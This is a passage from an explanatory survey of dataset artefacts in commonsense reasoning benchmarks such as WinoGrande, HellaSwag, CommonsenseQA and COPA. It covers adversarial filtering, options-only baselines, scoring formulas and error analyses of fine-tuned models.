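1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set these aside for good, and use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector. This happens only once.
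2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the answer from the vector, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions.
3. Have each classifier predict the answers to all the questions it was not trained on.
4. Give each question a score:

   score = correct predictions / all predictions

5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to 500 of them, as long as they score at least 0.75.
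6. Go back to step 2, and stop when a round removes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 are left.

Here is a small example with invented numbers, in which the algorithm may remove only one question per round.

| Question | Correct predictions | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 of 50 | 0.94 | removed |
| B | 39 of 50 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| C | 34 of 50 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
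| D | 23 of 50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Questions A and B both exceed the 0.75 threshold in round 1, but the filter removes only A. If A and B share a pattern, removing A makes that pattern rarer in the training data, and the new classifiers predict B less reliably. B's score drops below 0.75, so B stays in the dataset. Removing both at once would have discarded B unnecessarily.

On WinoGrande, AFLite took about 70 rounds to reduce the 47,000 questions to 12,282. Each question had about 50 predictions in the first round but only about a dozen by the end, because most of the remaining questions were in each classifier's training set. The later removals therefore depended more on luck.

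Some of the removed questions have a pattern that would be hard to find by counting words. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. The positive word "exciting" goes with the balls he loves, and in the twin question, "dull" goes with the blocks he ignores. A model can match positive with positive and negative with negative without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. The filter kept the question about Robert and Samuel getting ready for school, which has no such pattern.

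To measure the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the vectors of questions whose answer is the first option with those whose answer is the second, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. AFLite reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12, while removing questions at random left it at 2.51 and a filter based on word statistics left it at 2.42. This shows that AFLite works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the remaining questions test commonsense, because AFLite removes the questions whose answers these vectors reveal.

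On the filtered test set, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people 94.0%. RoBERTa had trained on nearly 41,000 questions, including about 31,000 that AFLite had filtered out. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it scored no better than chance. Yet it scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the full set. RoBERTa must therefore learn something from the removed questions that helps with the ones that remain. The scores alone don't show whether it learns genuine knowledge, just how the task works, or how to exploit traces of artefacts that AFLite left in the test set.

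### Does filtering remove the right questions?

The best evidence for AFLite comes from Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), who tested it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* on data with an artefact they had planted. They arranged points in rings, so that a linear classifier could not separate the two classes, and then gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed their class. On the dataset with the widest gap between the rings, filtering lowered the linear classifier's score from 83.5% to 50.7%. A more flexible classifier, which could learn the shape of the rings, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. So AFLite had removed most of the artefact's benefit and left the real task largely intact.

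The results on real data were less clear. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set was not the main reason, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random selection of the same size. They then trained RoBERTa on a less heavily filtered version and tested it on HANS, a set of inference questions that models tend to get wrong if they rely on word overlap. It scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% on the three types of question, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. The differences on several other tests were small and went in both directions, so filtering seems mainly to have reduced RoBERTa's reliance on word overlap.

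Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove questions that are easy for good reasons. In one removed example, the premise is that a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is that a man smiles. A test of inference should contain some questions like this.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, raise this as a general objection. If the filter model has already mastered a skill, filtering can remove the questions that test it, even though the task requires that skill. The remaining questions are less varied, and a later model that lacks the skill is not penalised. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes a dilemma in which too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful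 information.

Filtering can also undo a dataset's design. AFLite often removes one twin and keeps the other, which weakens the protection twins provide. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the filtered questions have lost their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. It also points out that many of the filtered sentences don't meet the criteria for a Winograd schema in the first place.

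### Is a filtered test fair to the model that filtered it?

Bowman and Dahl also worry that filtering rewards models for being different instead of better. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher builds a test from the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores zero and B scores about 80%. Real filters are less extreme, but a developer could still get a higher score by making a model whose mistakes differ from the filter's.

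In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used AFLite to filter the development sets of CosmosQA, Social IQa, SNLI and MultiNLI with 18 different pretrained models in turn, then tested all 18 on each filtered set. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it had been the filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. It changed most on the two inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, where a strong filter could push every model's score into a range so narrow that a few questions could change the order. No model scored above 45% on MultiNLI after the strongest filtering, although most had scored between 80% and 90% before. On CosmosQA and Social IQa, better models still tended to rank higher.

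The HellaSwag paper contains a partial reply. The larger BERT was used as the filter but still scored highest on the finished test, and all the other models did badly too. However, the others were weaker to begin with, so BERT could have been penalised and still kept its lead. The smaller BERT may show such a penalty. It scored higher than GPT on SWAG but slightly lower on HellaSwag, as expected if filtering penalises models similar to the filter. GPT was also used to write the distractors, which could have affected the comparison.

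Filtering is unfair to the model used as the filter, but it also makes a test harder for unrelated models. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with a much weaker model that did not use RoBERTa's vectors, RoBERTa still lost 13.7 points. BERT scored lower on the set filtered with RoBERTa (57.0%) than on the one filtered with BERT itself (61.8%). Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters generally lowered the scores of all models.

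A filtered test's difficulty depends heavily on how strong the filter is compared with the model taking the test. On unchecked WikiHow questions, the larger BERT scored about 41% when it had been the filter, but 63% when the filter had been the smaller BERT, which has a third as many parameters. Zellers and colleagues emphasise that 63% is still far from solving the task, but they expected to have to build new versions of the test with newer generators and filters as models improved. WinoGrande's difficulty has not lasted either, as *WinoWhat* reports that GPT-4 reached 87.5% on it.

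Stronger filters also leave questions that people disagree about more often. Phang and colleagues found this in SNLI and MultiNLI, which record five people's labels for each development question. Some of these questions may be truly difficult, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Comparisons between models then depend most on the questions with the least certain answers. Filtering with several different models together might make the test fairer, but Phang and colleagues expect it would still select too many disputed questions, because every filter they tried did so. They suggest collecting more human labels for such questions and testing whether models can predict the distribution of people's answers. They also advise against judging a filtered test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

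## How much can a model get right without the question?

BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG without the context. Models that see only the answer options also score far above chance on HellaSwag, PIQA and the Story Cloze Test, but do no better than guessing on CommonsenseQA. These scores need careful interpretation because they depend on how much training the model had, and because a model can sometimes reject a wrong option for a good reason.

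### Running the test

A model's score from the options alone can be compared with chance or with the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the position that most often holds the right answer. In CommonsenseQA's development set, where each question has five options, chance is 20% and the majority baseline is 20.9%, from always choosing the second option. The majority baseline is relevant to models that read all the options together, but chance is the fairer comparison for a model that scores each option independently, because it has no access to their positions. On the set's 1,221 questions, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 18% and 22%.

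Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, trained new models on the answer options alone for PIQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2021), in *None the wiser?*, did the same for SWAG and HellaSwag, and also tested ordinarily trained models with the context removed. When given only the endings in HellaSwag, ALBERT, an encoder related to BERT, scored 76.2% after training on endings alone and 61.4% after ordinary training. The lower figure is a better guide to what an ordinary model can get from the endings, although removing the context may also disrupt a model trained with it.

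In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without training it on the tests. They picked the option whose text Gopher gave the highest probability.

The table below also includes two results for the Story Cloze Test, one from *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) and one that Cai and colleagues published at about the same time. The row for COPA, a test about causes and effects, comes from *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019). COMET(BART) is a text-generating model further trained on a collection of commonsense facts.

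| Test | Study | Model | Training | Options alone | Full question | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | Schwartz and colleagues, 2017 | linear classifier | endings only | 72.4% | 75.2% (with a language model) | 50% |
| Story Cloze | Cai and colleagues, 2017 | EndingsOnly | endings only | 72.5% | – | 50% |
| COPA | Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019 | RoBERTa | options only | 59.6% | 87.7% | 50% |
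| CODAH | *CODAH*, 2019 | BERT | options only | 52.2% | 67.5% | 25% |
| CODAH | *CODAH*, 2019 | OpenAI GPT | options only | 53.4% | 62.3% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2021 | ALBERT | options only | 76.2% | 85.4% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2021 | RoBERTa | options only | 70.5% | 81.3% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2021 | BERT | options only | 36.8% | 41.1% | 25% |
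| PIQA | Branco and colleagues, 2021 | RoBERTa | options only | 73.5% | 79.5% | 50% |
| ARC | Branco and colleagues, 2021 | RoBERTa | options only | 24.5% | 43.5% | 25% |
| ARC | Branco and colleagues, 2021 | COMET(BART) | options only | 34.4% | 42.2% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | Branco and colleagues, 2021 | RoBERTa | options only | 21.8% | 73.8% | 20% |
| CommonsenseQA | Branco and colleagues, 2021 | COMET(BART) | options only | 18.4% | 72.7% | 20% |
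| HellaSwag | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021 | Gopher | none | 57.0% | 79.1% | 25% |
| PIQA | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021 | Gopher | none | 73.2% | 80.5% | 50% |
| Social IQa | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021 | Gopher | none | 36.3% | 50.2% | 33.3% |
| WinoGrande | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021 | Gopher | none | 50.8% | 71.1% | 50% |

### Why the scores differ so much

Schwartz and colleagues built a classifier for Story Cloze that used only an ending's length, short sequences of words and parts of speech, and sequences of four characters. It correctly labelled 64.5% of endings as right or wrong when it judged them one at a time, and picked the right ending from 72.4% of pairs. Differences between two people's styles cannot explain this result, because the same worker wrote both endings of each story. Right endings were slightly longer (8.75 words against 8.47) and had more pronouns, while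 wrong endings had more negative words such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues conclude that people write differently when asked to write something wrong. If so, hiring new writers for the test set, as Geva and colleagues recommend, would probably not remove this artefact, because the new writers would also have to write both right and wrong endings.

Adversarial filtering protected HellaSwag much better against BERT, which had selected the distractors, than against newer models. Without the context, BERT scored only 36.8%, while RoBERTa and ALBERT scored over 70%. Kavumba and colleagues point out that this could be because the newer models are stronger than BERT or merely because they are different from it. Single words do not seem to give the answer away, because a classifier that used only the words in each ending scored below the majority baseline.

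ALBERT or RoBERTa could answer 84% of HellaSwag's development questions from the endings alone. An ordinary ALBERT model that also saw the context scored 95.7% on these questions and 29.8% on the rest. This contrast probably exaggerates how much ALBERT depends on the endings, because the remaining questions are those whose endings had misled the models, and those endings can still mislead a model that sees the context.

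CommonsenseQA does best in this comparison, with RoBERTa's 21.8% within the range expected from guessing. One likely reason is that its questions come in sets of three, in which each target is right once and wrong twice. A model that always recognised the worker-written distractor could score 25% by guessing among the other four options, so RoBERTa evidently could not recognise these distractors reliably.

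This is compatible with Geva and colleagues' finding that BERT learned the habits of individual CommonsenseQA writers. A habit may lie in how a writer matches questions to answers, in which case a model would need to see both to use it.

Branco and colleagues also looked for shortcuts by replacing words with close synonyms until the model made a mistake. RoBERTa lost 27% of its accuracy on CommonsenseQA and 62% on PIQA, which fits the idea that PIQA has more artefacts. But it lost the most on ARC (64%), where it had scored no better than chance from the options alone, so sensitivity to synonyms is not a reliable sign that the options give the answer away.

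### What a model can do without training

Gopher had no training questions to learn a dataset's patterns from, so its score on the options alone shows how often the right answer is the more probable text. This is common in HellaSwag and PIQA, but Gopher's scores on Social IQa and WinoGrande were close to chance.

The comparison helps to explain PIQA's high score. A smaller Gopher model, with about as many parameters as RoBERTa, scored 65.9% on PIQA's solutions without training on them, while RoBERTa scored 73.5% after training. If the two models are otherwise comparable, a model can achieve about two-thirds of RoBERTa's lead over chance without learning how PIQA's writers worked.

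Larger models also do better on the options alone. From the smallest Gopher model to the largest, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 28.0% to 79.1% with the context and from 25.8% to 57.0% without it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap between the two scores, which grew from 2 to 22 points on HellaSwag but only from 2 to 7 on PIQA.

The way researchers calculate the score makes a large difference too. Hoffmann and colleagues tried different scoring formulas and ways of presenting the question on a Gopher model with seven billion parameters. The best choices beat the worst by 19.7 points on HellaSwag (70.5% against 50.8%) and by 16.2 points on PIQA, but by only 4.6 on Social IQa and 2.3 on WinoGrande. The formula mattered most. If x is the question and y is an option, the three formulas are:

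- total: log p(y | x)
- average: log p(y | x) divided by the number of word pieces in y
- gain from the question: log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | 3 | 6 |
| Total, with the question | −6 | −9 |
| Average, with the question | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Total, without the question | −12 | −10 |
| Gain from the question | 6 | 1 |

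Option A scores better on the total and the gain, but option B scores better on the average. The model and its knowledge are the same in each case.

The average gave the best results on most of the tests. It does not correct for how probable an option is on its own, so on HellaSwag it may benefit from the same cue that lets Gopher score 57.0% without the context. But correcting for this can also raise scores. On the Story Cloze Test, the language model that Schwartz and colleagues used scored 55% with the total and 67.7% with the gain.

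### Finding words that predict the answer

A partial-input score does not identify the cue. The simplest candidates are single words, and the z-test that Gardner and colleagues applied to SNLI can find them in multiple-choice tests as well. The share of right answers expected by chance, p₀, then replaces 0.5 in the formula:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n counts the options that contain the word, and p̂ is the share of them that are right. Suppose a word appears in 100 options of a four-option test. By chance, about 25 of them should be right answers. If 40 are, then

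z = (0.40 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.15 / 0.0433 ≈ 3.5

For a single word, chance would produce a result this high less than once in a thousand tries, but among 10,000 such words, a few would reach it by luck. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words they test. With as many words as in SNLI, this raises the threshold to a z-score of about 5, so the word in the example would have to appear in about 47 right answers instead of 40.

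The chance share needs adjusting when some labels are more common than others. *CKBP v2* (2023), which introduces a set of commonsense statements for models to judge, uses each label's share of the whole dataset as p₀ and ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times. By this method, 83 of its 3,852 words are artefacts.

The formula also treats the options as independent, which is not quite true when a word appears in two options of the same question, since at most one can be right. Branco and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only questions in which a single option contains the word. In CommonsenseQA, "store" appears in exactly one option in 7% of questions, and that option is right 24% of the time instead of the expected 20%. An option with "in" is right only 12% of the time. Branco and colleagues conclude that such cues are too weak and too rare to explain the models' scores. However,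 they count a word as useful only if it points towards the right answer, although a word like "in" could help a model rule out an option.

In the COPA training set, "was" appears in exactly one of the two alternatives in 55 questions, and that alternative is right 61.8% of the time, which gives a z of only about 1.8. None of the five most widespread words has a z much beyond 2 in either direction. Yet RoBERTa scores 59.6% on the 500 test questions when given only the alternatives, which is more than four standard errors above chance. It must therefore have combined many weak cues or used something other than single words.

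### Cancelling word cues with mirrored questions

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues removed COPA's word cues by giving every training question a mirrored partner. In one original question, the premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the model must choose whether the cause was "I bleached the shirt" or "I patched the shirt". The mirrored question has the same two alternatives, but its premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole, so the second is right. Each alternative is right once and wrong once, so every word in it appears equally often in right and wrong answers. Five fluent English speakers wrote 500 new premises for this dataset, Balanced COPA. Human accuracy was 97% on a sample of the balanced set and 100% on a sample of the original.

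Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues then trained BERT and RoBERTa on each version and tested them on COPA's original test set. They split the test set into 190 easy questions, which RoBERTa had answered correctly from the alternatives alone in all three of its training runs, and 310 hard ones.

| Model | Training set | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
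| BERT | balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

BERT lost nine points on the easy questions but gained slightly on the hard ones, so its overall score hardly changed. It had relied on the cues when they were available, but it could do almost as well without them. Some of a model's lead on easy questions may therefore reflect real knowledge.

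RoBERTa changed less, but its six-point gap between easy and hard questions disappeared after balanced training, so Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it does not appear to rely on superficial cues. Its gain on the hard questions may have come from the size of the balanced set, which has twice as many questions as the original. When they trained RoBERTa on only half of the balanced set, it scored 85.4% on the hard questions, almost the same as with the original set.

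Because writing mirrored questions by hand is slow, Kavumba and colleagues later automated a similar method. They added the option "None of the above" to every question and created partner questions with a different context, for which that option was the right answer. When the training set was kept the same size, ALBERT's score on the hard HellaSwag questions rose from 29.8% to 37.0%, but RoBERTa's fell from 39.1% to 38.4%.

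Mirroring balances the words in the options, but a model may still find a cue by combining the options with part of the question. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a reason and a claim and chooses which of two assumptions connects them. Branco and colleagues used a version that had already been balanced in a similar way, so the assumption containing "not" was correct exactly half of the time. RoBERTa scored 50.0% given the reason and the assumptions, but 78.5% given the claim and the assumptions, close to the 83.1% it scored with all three.

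Branco and colleagues treat this as evidence of a shortcut, but their example suggests another explanation. The claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and one of the assumptions is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A person could reject that assumption without seeing the reason given for the claim.

### Is a high score always a sign of an artefact?

The same objection applies when a model sees only the options, as with the dough and the kite in SWAG. *CODAH* contains a similar wrong ending, in which someone phones his mother to say he doesn't have his phone, so part of BERT's 52.2% may reflect common sense. Branco and colleagues rejected this explanation for PIQA because, they write, its wrong solutions are not always blatantly nonsensical. But common sense could explain the score even if only some of them are. A model that can rule out the wrong solution in half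 of the questions and guesses on the rest will score 75%, slightly more than RoBERTa did.

Large language models may also be able to infer the missing question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They gave the models 5 to 25 solved examples with the questions removed, then new sets of options to choose from. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and LLaMA-2, the largest model, scored 58.5% on HellaSwag.

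To check for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues gave the models each question with either four copies of the right answer or four blank options, and asked for the correct letter. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do well, and none scored much above the baseline. This makes exact memorisation of the test unlikely, but a model could still have seen the questions with their options in a different order.

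They also trained T5 on the options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but barely beat the majority baseline on ARC. This is good evidence that the two tests differ. HellaSwag's endings contain patterns that a model can learn from training examples, whereas the larger models' success on ARC seems to depend on knowledge from pretraining.

Some of that success may come from guessing the question. Given the options glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle and apple core, one model guessed that the question was which is most likely to be biodegradable, when the real question was which would decay fastest. Balepur and colleagues examined 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 invented a question from a set of ARC options and then chose the right answer. In 43 of them, at least one option answered the invented question, and in 42% of those 43 the invented question meant the same as the original. In 50 cases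 where LLaMA-2 chose a wrong answer, its question never matched the original. Guessing the question therefore explains at most about 18 of the 50 successes. The rest need another explanation, such as artefacts, other kinds of reasoning or luck.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Reasoning raised accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Longer reasoning did little to raise accuracy.

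They then read 180 of the models' written solutions to ARC questions. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number, and these cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer.

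These findings support the idea that a high score can come from reasoning, but written reasoning is not always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks, such as planting cues in the options to see whether the models mentioned them, but still consider the written reasoning only soft evidence. They also cannot rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

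Even legitimate reasoning from the options can make a score misleading if the aim is to predict how a model will do without them. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this effect with 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, PIQA and WinoGrande. They compared accuracy with options, A_MC, to accuracy when the model had to write its own answer, A_FT. For questions with k options, the excess is

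E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly without seeing the options. If it then saw the options and guessed on the remaining 30%, it would score 77.5%. If it scores 85% instead, E is 7.5 points, which is what it gained from the options beyond lucky guesses.

Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored substantially higher than they did without options, even when Raman and colleagues matched each free-text answer to the closest option. When the models had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options. Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" in some questions also reduced the gain from seeing the options. Making the distractors harder did not reliably reduce the gain, and for some models it increased it.

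## Which questions do fine-tuned models get wrong?

RoBERTa cannot pick out CommonsenseQA's correct answers from the options alone, so a model that does well on it must be using the question too. Mistakes on CommonsenseQA are therefore a better guide to what models lack than mistakes on SWAG or HellaSwag. Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 of the development questions by type and measured how often BERT-large answered each type correctly.

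| Type of question | Example | Key | Distractor | Accuracy | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface clue points to the key | What does someone who laughs at a surprise have a good sense of? | humor | laughter | 77.7% | 35% |
| Negation or antonym | Where do you keep a pillow case when it is not being used? | drawer | bedroom | 42.8% | 7% |
| Factual knowledge | How many hours are in a day? | twenty four | week | 38.4% | 13% |
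| Granularity | Where is a well-used toy car likely to be? | child's room | own home | 35.4% | 31% |
| Several conditions | What can you store a book in while traveling? | suitcase | library of congress | 23.8% | 23% |

"Sense of humor" is a stock phrase that any model trained on enough English can complete. Pillow cases go with bedrooms, and only the words "not being used" make a drawer the better answer. The Library of Congress stores books but is no use to a traveler, so a model that ignores the travel condition may prefer it to the suitcase. In the granularity example, both answers are true, because a toy car in a child's room is also in the child's home. Choosing the more specific answer, which is the expected one, depends more on knowing how people answer questions than on knowing about toys.

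The shares add up to 109% because some questions belong to more than one type. Only seven questions involve negation or antonyms, and BERT got three of them right, so its true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. The analysis shows that BERT did much better when there was a surface clue, but the samples are too small to rank the four harder types.

A surface clue may be a feature of English rather than an artefact of how the dataset was made. For example, BERT could have learned the phrase "sense of humor" in pretraining. High accuracy on questions with surface clues shows that BERT uses associations between words, some of which are real knowledge.

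### The right topic but the wrong option

Talmor and colleagues used two controls that help to explain the errors. One used random distractors, and the other kept all questions about a source concept, such as "river", on the same side of the data split.

| Model | Trained on CommonsenseQA? | Random split | Random split, random distractors | Split by source concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | yes | 55.9% | 92.3% | 63.6% |
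| OpenAI GPT | yes | 45.5% | 87.2% | 55.5% |
| Simple matching of averaged word vectors | yes | 31.5% | 74.8% | 34.2% |
| Similarity of word vectors | no | 29.1% | 54.0% | 30.3% |
| Older language model | no | 26.1% | 39.6% | 26.0% |

BERT got about 44% of questions wrong with the real distractors but only 8% with random ones, so most of its errors depend on the distractors being close to the answer. It can find the right topic, but that takes little common sense, since a model that averages word vectors and ignores word order answered 74.8% of questions correctly with random distractors.

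Later studies of stronger models also found many errors where the answer options were close. These studies are *Graph-Based Reasoning over Heterogeneous External Knowledge for Commonsense Question Answering* (Lv, Guo and colleagues, 2019), *Benchmarking Knowledge-Enhanced Commonsense Question Answering via Knowledge-to-Text Transformation* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2021) and *JointLK* (2021). The models in the next table received facts from ConceptNet along with each question, and one also received sentences from Wikipedia. XLNet is another pretrained model of BERT's generation.

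| Study | Model | Errors examined | Needed fact missing | Facts fit several options | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | XLNet | 50 | 10 | 38 | 2 with duplicate options |
| Bian and colleagues | XLNet | 50 | – | 21 | – |
| *JointLK* | RoBERTa | 100 | 39 | 25 | 23 with hard-to-follow questions |

The share of errors in which the facts fit several options ranges from 25% to 76% across studies, probably partly because each group of researchers defined its own categories. The way CommonsenseQA was built makes such errors likely. One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. ConceptNet links revolving doors to all five options (bank, library, department store, mall and New York), so these links don't help a model choose between them.

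Errors among close options have at least three possible explanations. The model may not have learned what separates the options, or it may have learned this but score them too imprecisely when it processes them one at a time. The options may also be equally good, which makes the answer key disputable. In an example from *JointLK*, a person or a cat could be found on a bed or in a comfortable chair, and the right choice may vary from person to person. Error counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

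### Errors that come from training

Some errors appear to come from the training questions. BERT scored 7.7 points lower on the random split than on the split by source concept, even though a model tested on the random split has often trained on other questions about the same concept, such as rivers.

Talmor and colleagues blame memorised answers, such as waterfall for any question about a river. All ten models trained on CommonsenseQA scored lower on the random split, by about five points on average, while the average score of the four models not trained on it hardly changed. The random split's test questions are therefore probably no harder in themselves. This is good evidence that training on the dataset causes some errors, but it doesn't prove that memorised answers are the reason.

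A model could also benefit from the design, because the correct answer to one river question is always wrong for the other two in the same set. The trained models evidently did not use this pattern enough to offset the harm.

CosmosQA has a similar problem with the option "None of the above". Huang and colleagues examined 100 errors made by a version of BERT with extra layers for relating the paragraph, question and answer:

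- In 33, the model chose something that goes against common sense, such as a mother leaving her baby alone at home because she can't find a daycare center.
- In 30, it had to combine information from several sentences of the paragraph.
- In 19, it had to make several inferences in a row. For example, a woman who chatted with friends until morning has a headache, and the question is what would have happened if she hadn't chatted with them.
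- In 14, the right answer was "None of the above".

"None of the above" is the correct answer to only 8.7% of the development questions, so these questions are overrepresented among the errors. If the sample is typical, the model got about half of them wrong, compared with about 30% of the others.

Huang and colleagues explain that the model would have to compare the other options to know that none of them is right. A model that scores each option independently can't do this. The way they built the dataset may also contribute. They replaced the weakest distractor with "None of the above" in 70% of the ordinary questions, and replaced the correct answer with it in 2,369 others. "None of the above" is therefore right in only about 9% of the questions that offer it, and a model can learn that it is usually wrong. Both explanations predict that models will fail to choose "None of the above" when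 it is right.

### Does supplying the missing facts help?

If errors come from missing knowledge, giving the model the relevant facts should remove them. Ma, Francis and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, added facts from ConceptNet to a BERT model that compares the answer options, which raised its accuracy on CommonsenseQA's development set from 64.1% to 67.3%. They then grouped the questions by the relation between the source concept and the answer.

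| Relation | Questions | Without facts | With facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | 596 | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Causes | 194 | 66.5% | 70.6% |
| CapableOf | 109 | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| Antonym | 92 | 55.4% | 60.9% |
| HasPrerequisite | 46 | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| HasSubevent | 39 | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| CausesDesire | 28 | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| Desires | 27 | 66.7% | 77.8% |

Accuracy rose for every relation, though the largest gain, on Desires, was only three questions. The rise fits the idea that BERT lacked some of the facts, but it could be partly an artefact. CommonsenseQA comes from ConceptNet, so these facts may also help a model spot the distractor that the worker made up, as TAU NLP warns.

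Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?*, ran similar experiments on PIQA, Social IQa and aNLI. In aNLI, a model reads how a situation began and ended and picks the better of two explanations for what happened in between. For each test, they retrieved sentences that might help and examined 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The model gave some of the wrong answers even though it had a relevant fact. In one question, Kendall takes a dog to a new dog park, and the model must predict what Kendall will want to do next. In the retrieved sentence, someone in the same situation wanted to socialize with other dog owners, but the model did not choose "meet other dog owners".

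Extra sentences can also mislead a model. On PIQA, they corrected 359 of the model's answers but made 166 right answers wrong. In 34 of the aNLI errors, the wrong option shared more words with the situation or the retrieved text than the right one did. For example, one story is about a family with too many bananas, and the retrieved text mentions banana splits. The wrong explanation is that Mary made pineapple splits, which repeats the word "splits" but doesn't use the bananas. Adding more facts won't necessarily stop a model from using word matching as a shortcut.

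Retrieved sentences are often only loosely relevant, so Mitra and colleagues also built an artificial test about family relationships, for which they could supply the exact facts. Supplying them raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 78.4% to 93.4%, so missing knowledge explains most of the errors on this test. Failure to combine facts explains many of the rest, since most were about grandparents and siblings, where the model had to combine two facts. Commonsense questions may be different, because it is often unclear which facts would settle them.

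### Does BERT connect the right concepts?

If BERT relied mainly on artefacts, it would have little need to connect an answer with the concept the question is about. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, looked for such connections in its attention heads. The smaller BERT has 144 of these heads, each of which determines how much each word influences the vector of every other word.

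For each attention head, Cui and colleagues checked which word of the question received the most weight from the correct answer. If the answer is "waterfall", the head should give the most weight to "river". A head that assigned weight at random would pick out the right concept 10.5% of the time. The best head did so 46.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 49.2% afterwards, while the average over all heads rose from 12.4% to 17.4%. Most of these links must come from pretraining, because only 15.8% of the concept pairs in the test questions also occur in the training questions. But a head that favored nouns would also do better than chance, so these figures alone are weak evidence of common sense.

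For each of the 12 attention heads in BERT's top layer, Cui and colleagues identified the answer option with the strongest link to the question's concept. On average, BERT chose that option 45.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. BERT was also more accurate when more heads had their strongest link to the right answer.

| Heads with the strongest link to the right answer | Questions | BERT's accuracy |
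|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 20.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 53.8% |
| 6 | 88 | 68.2% |
| 9 | 57 | 93.0% |
| 12 | 36 | 100% |

Disabling the heads that were best at identifying the right answer lowered BERT's accuracy faster than disabling the others. This suggests that BERT uses these heads to answer.

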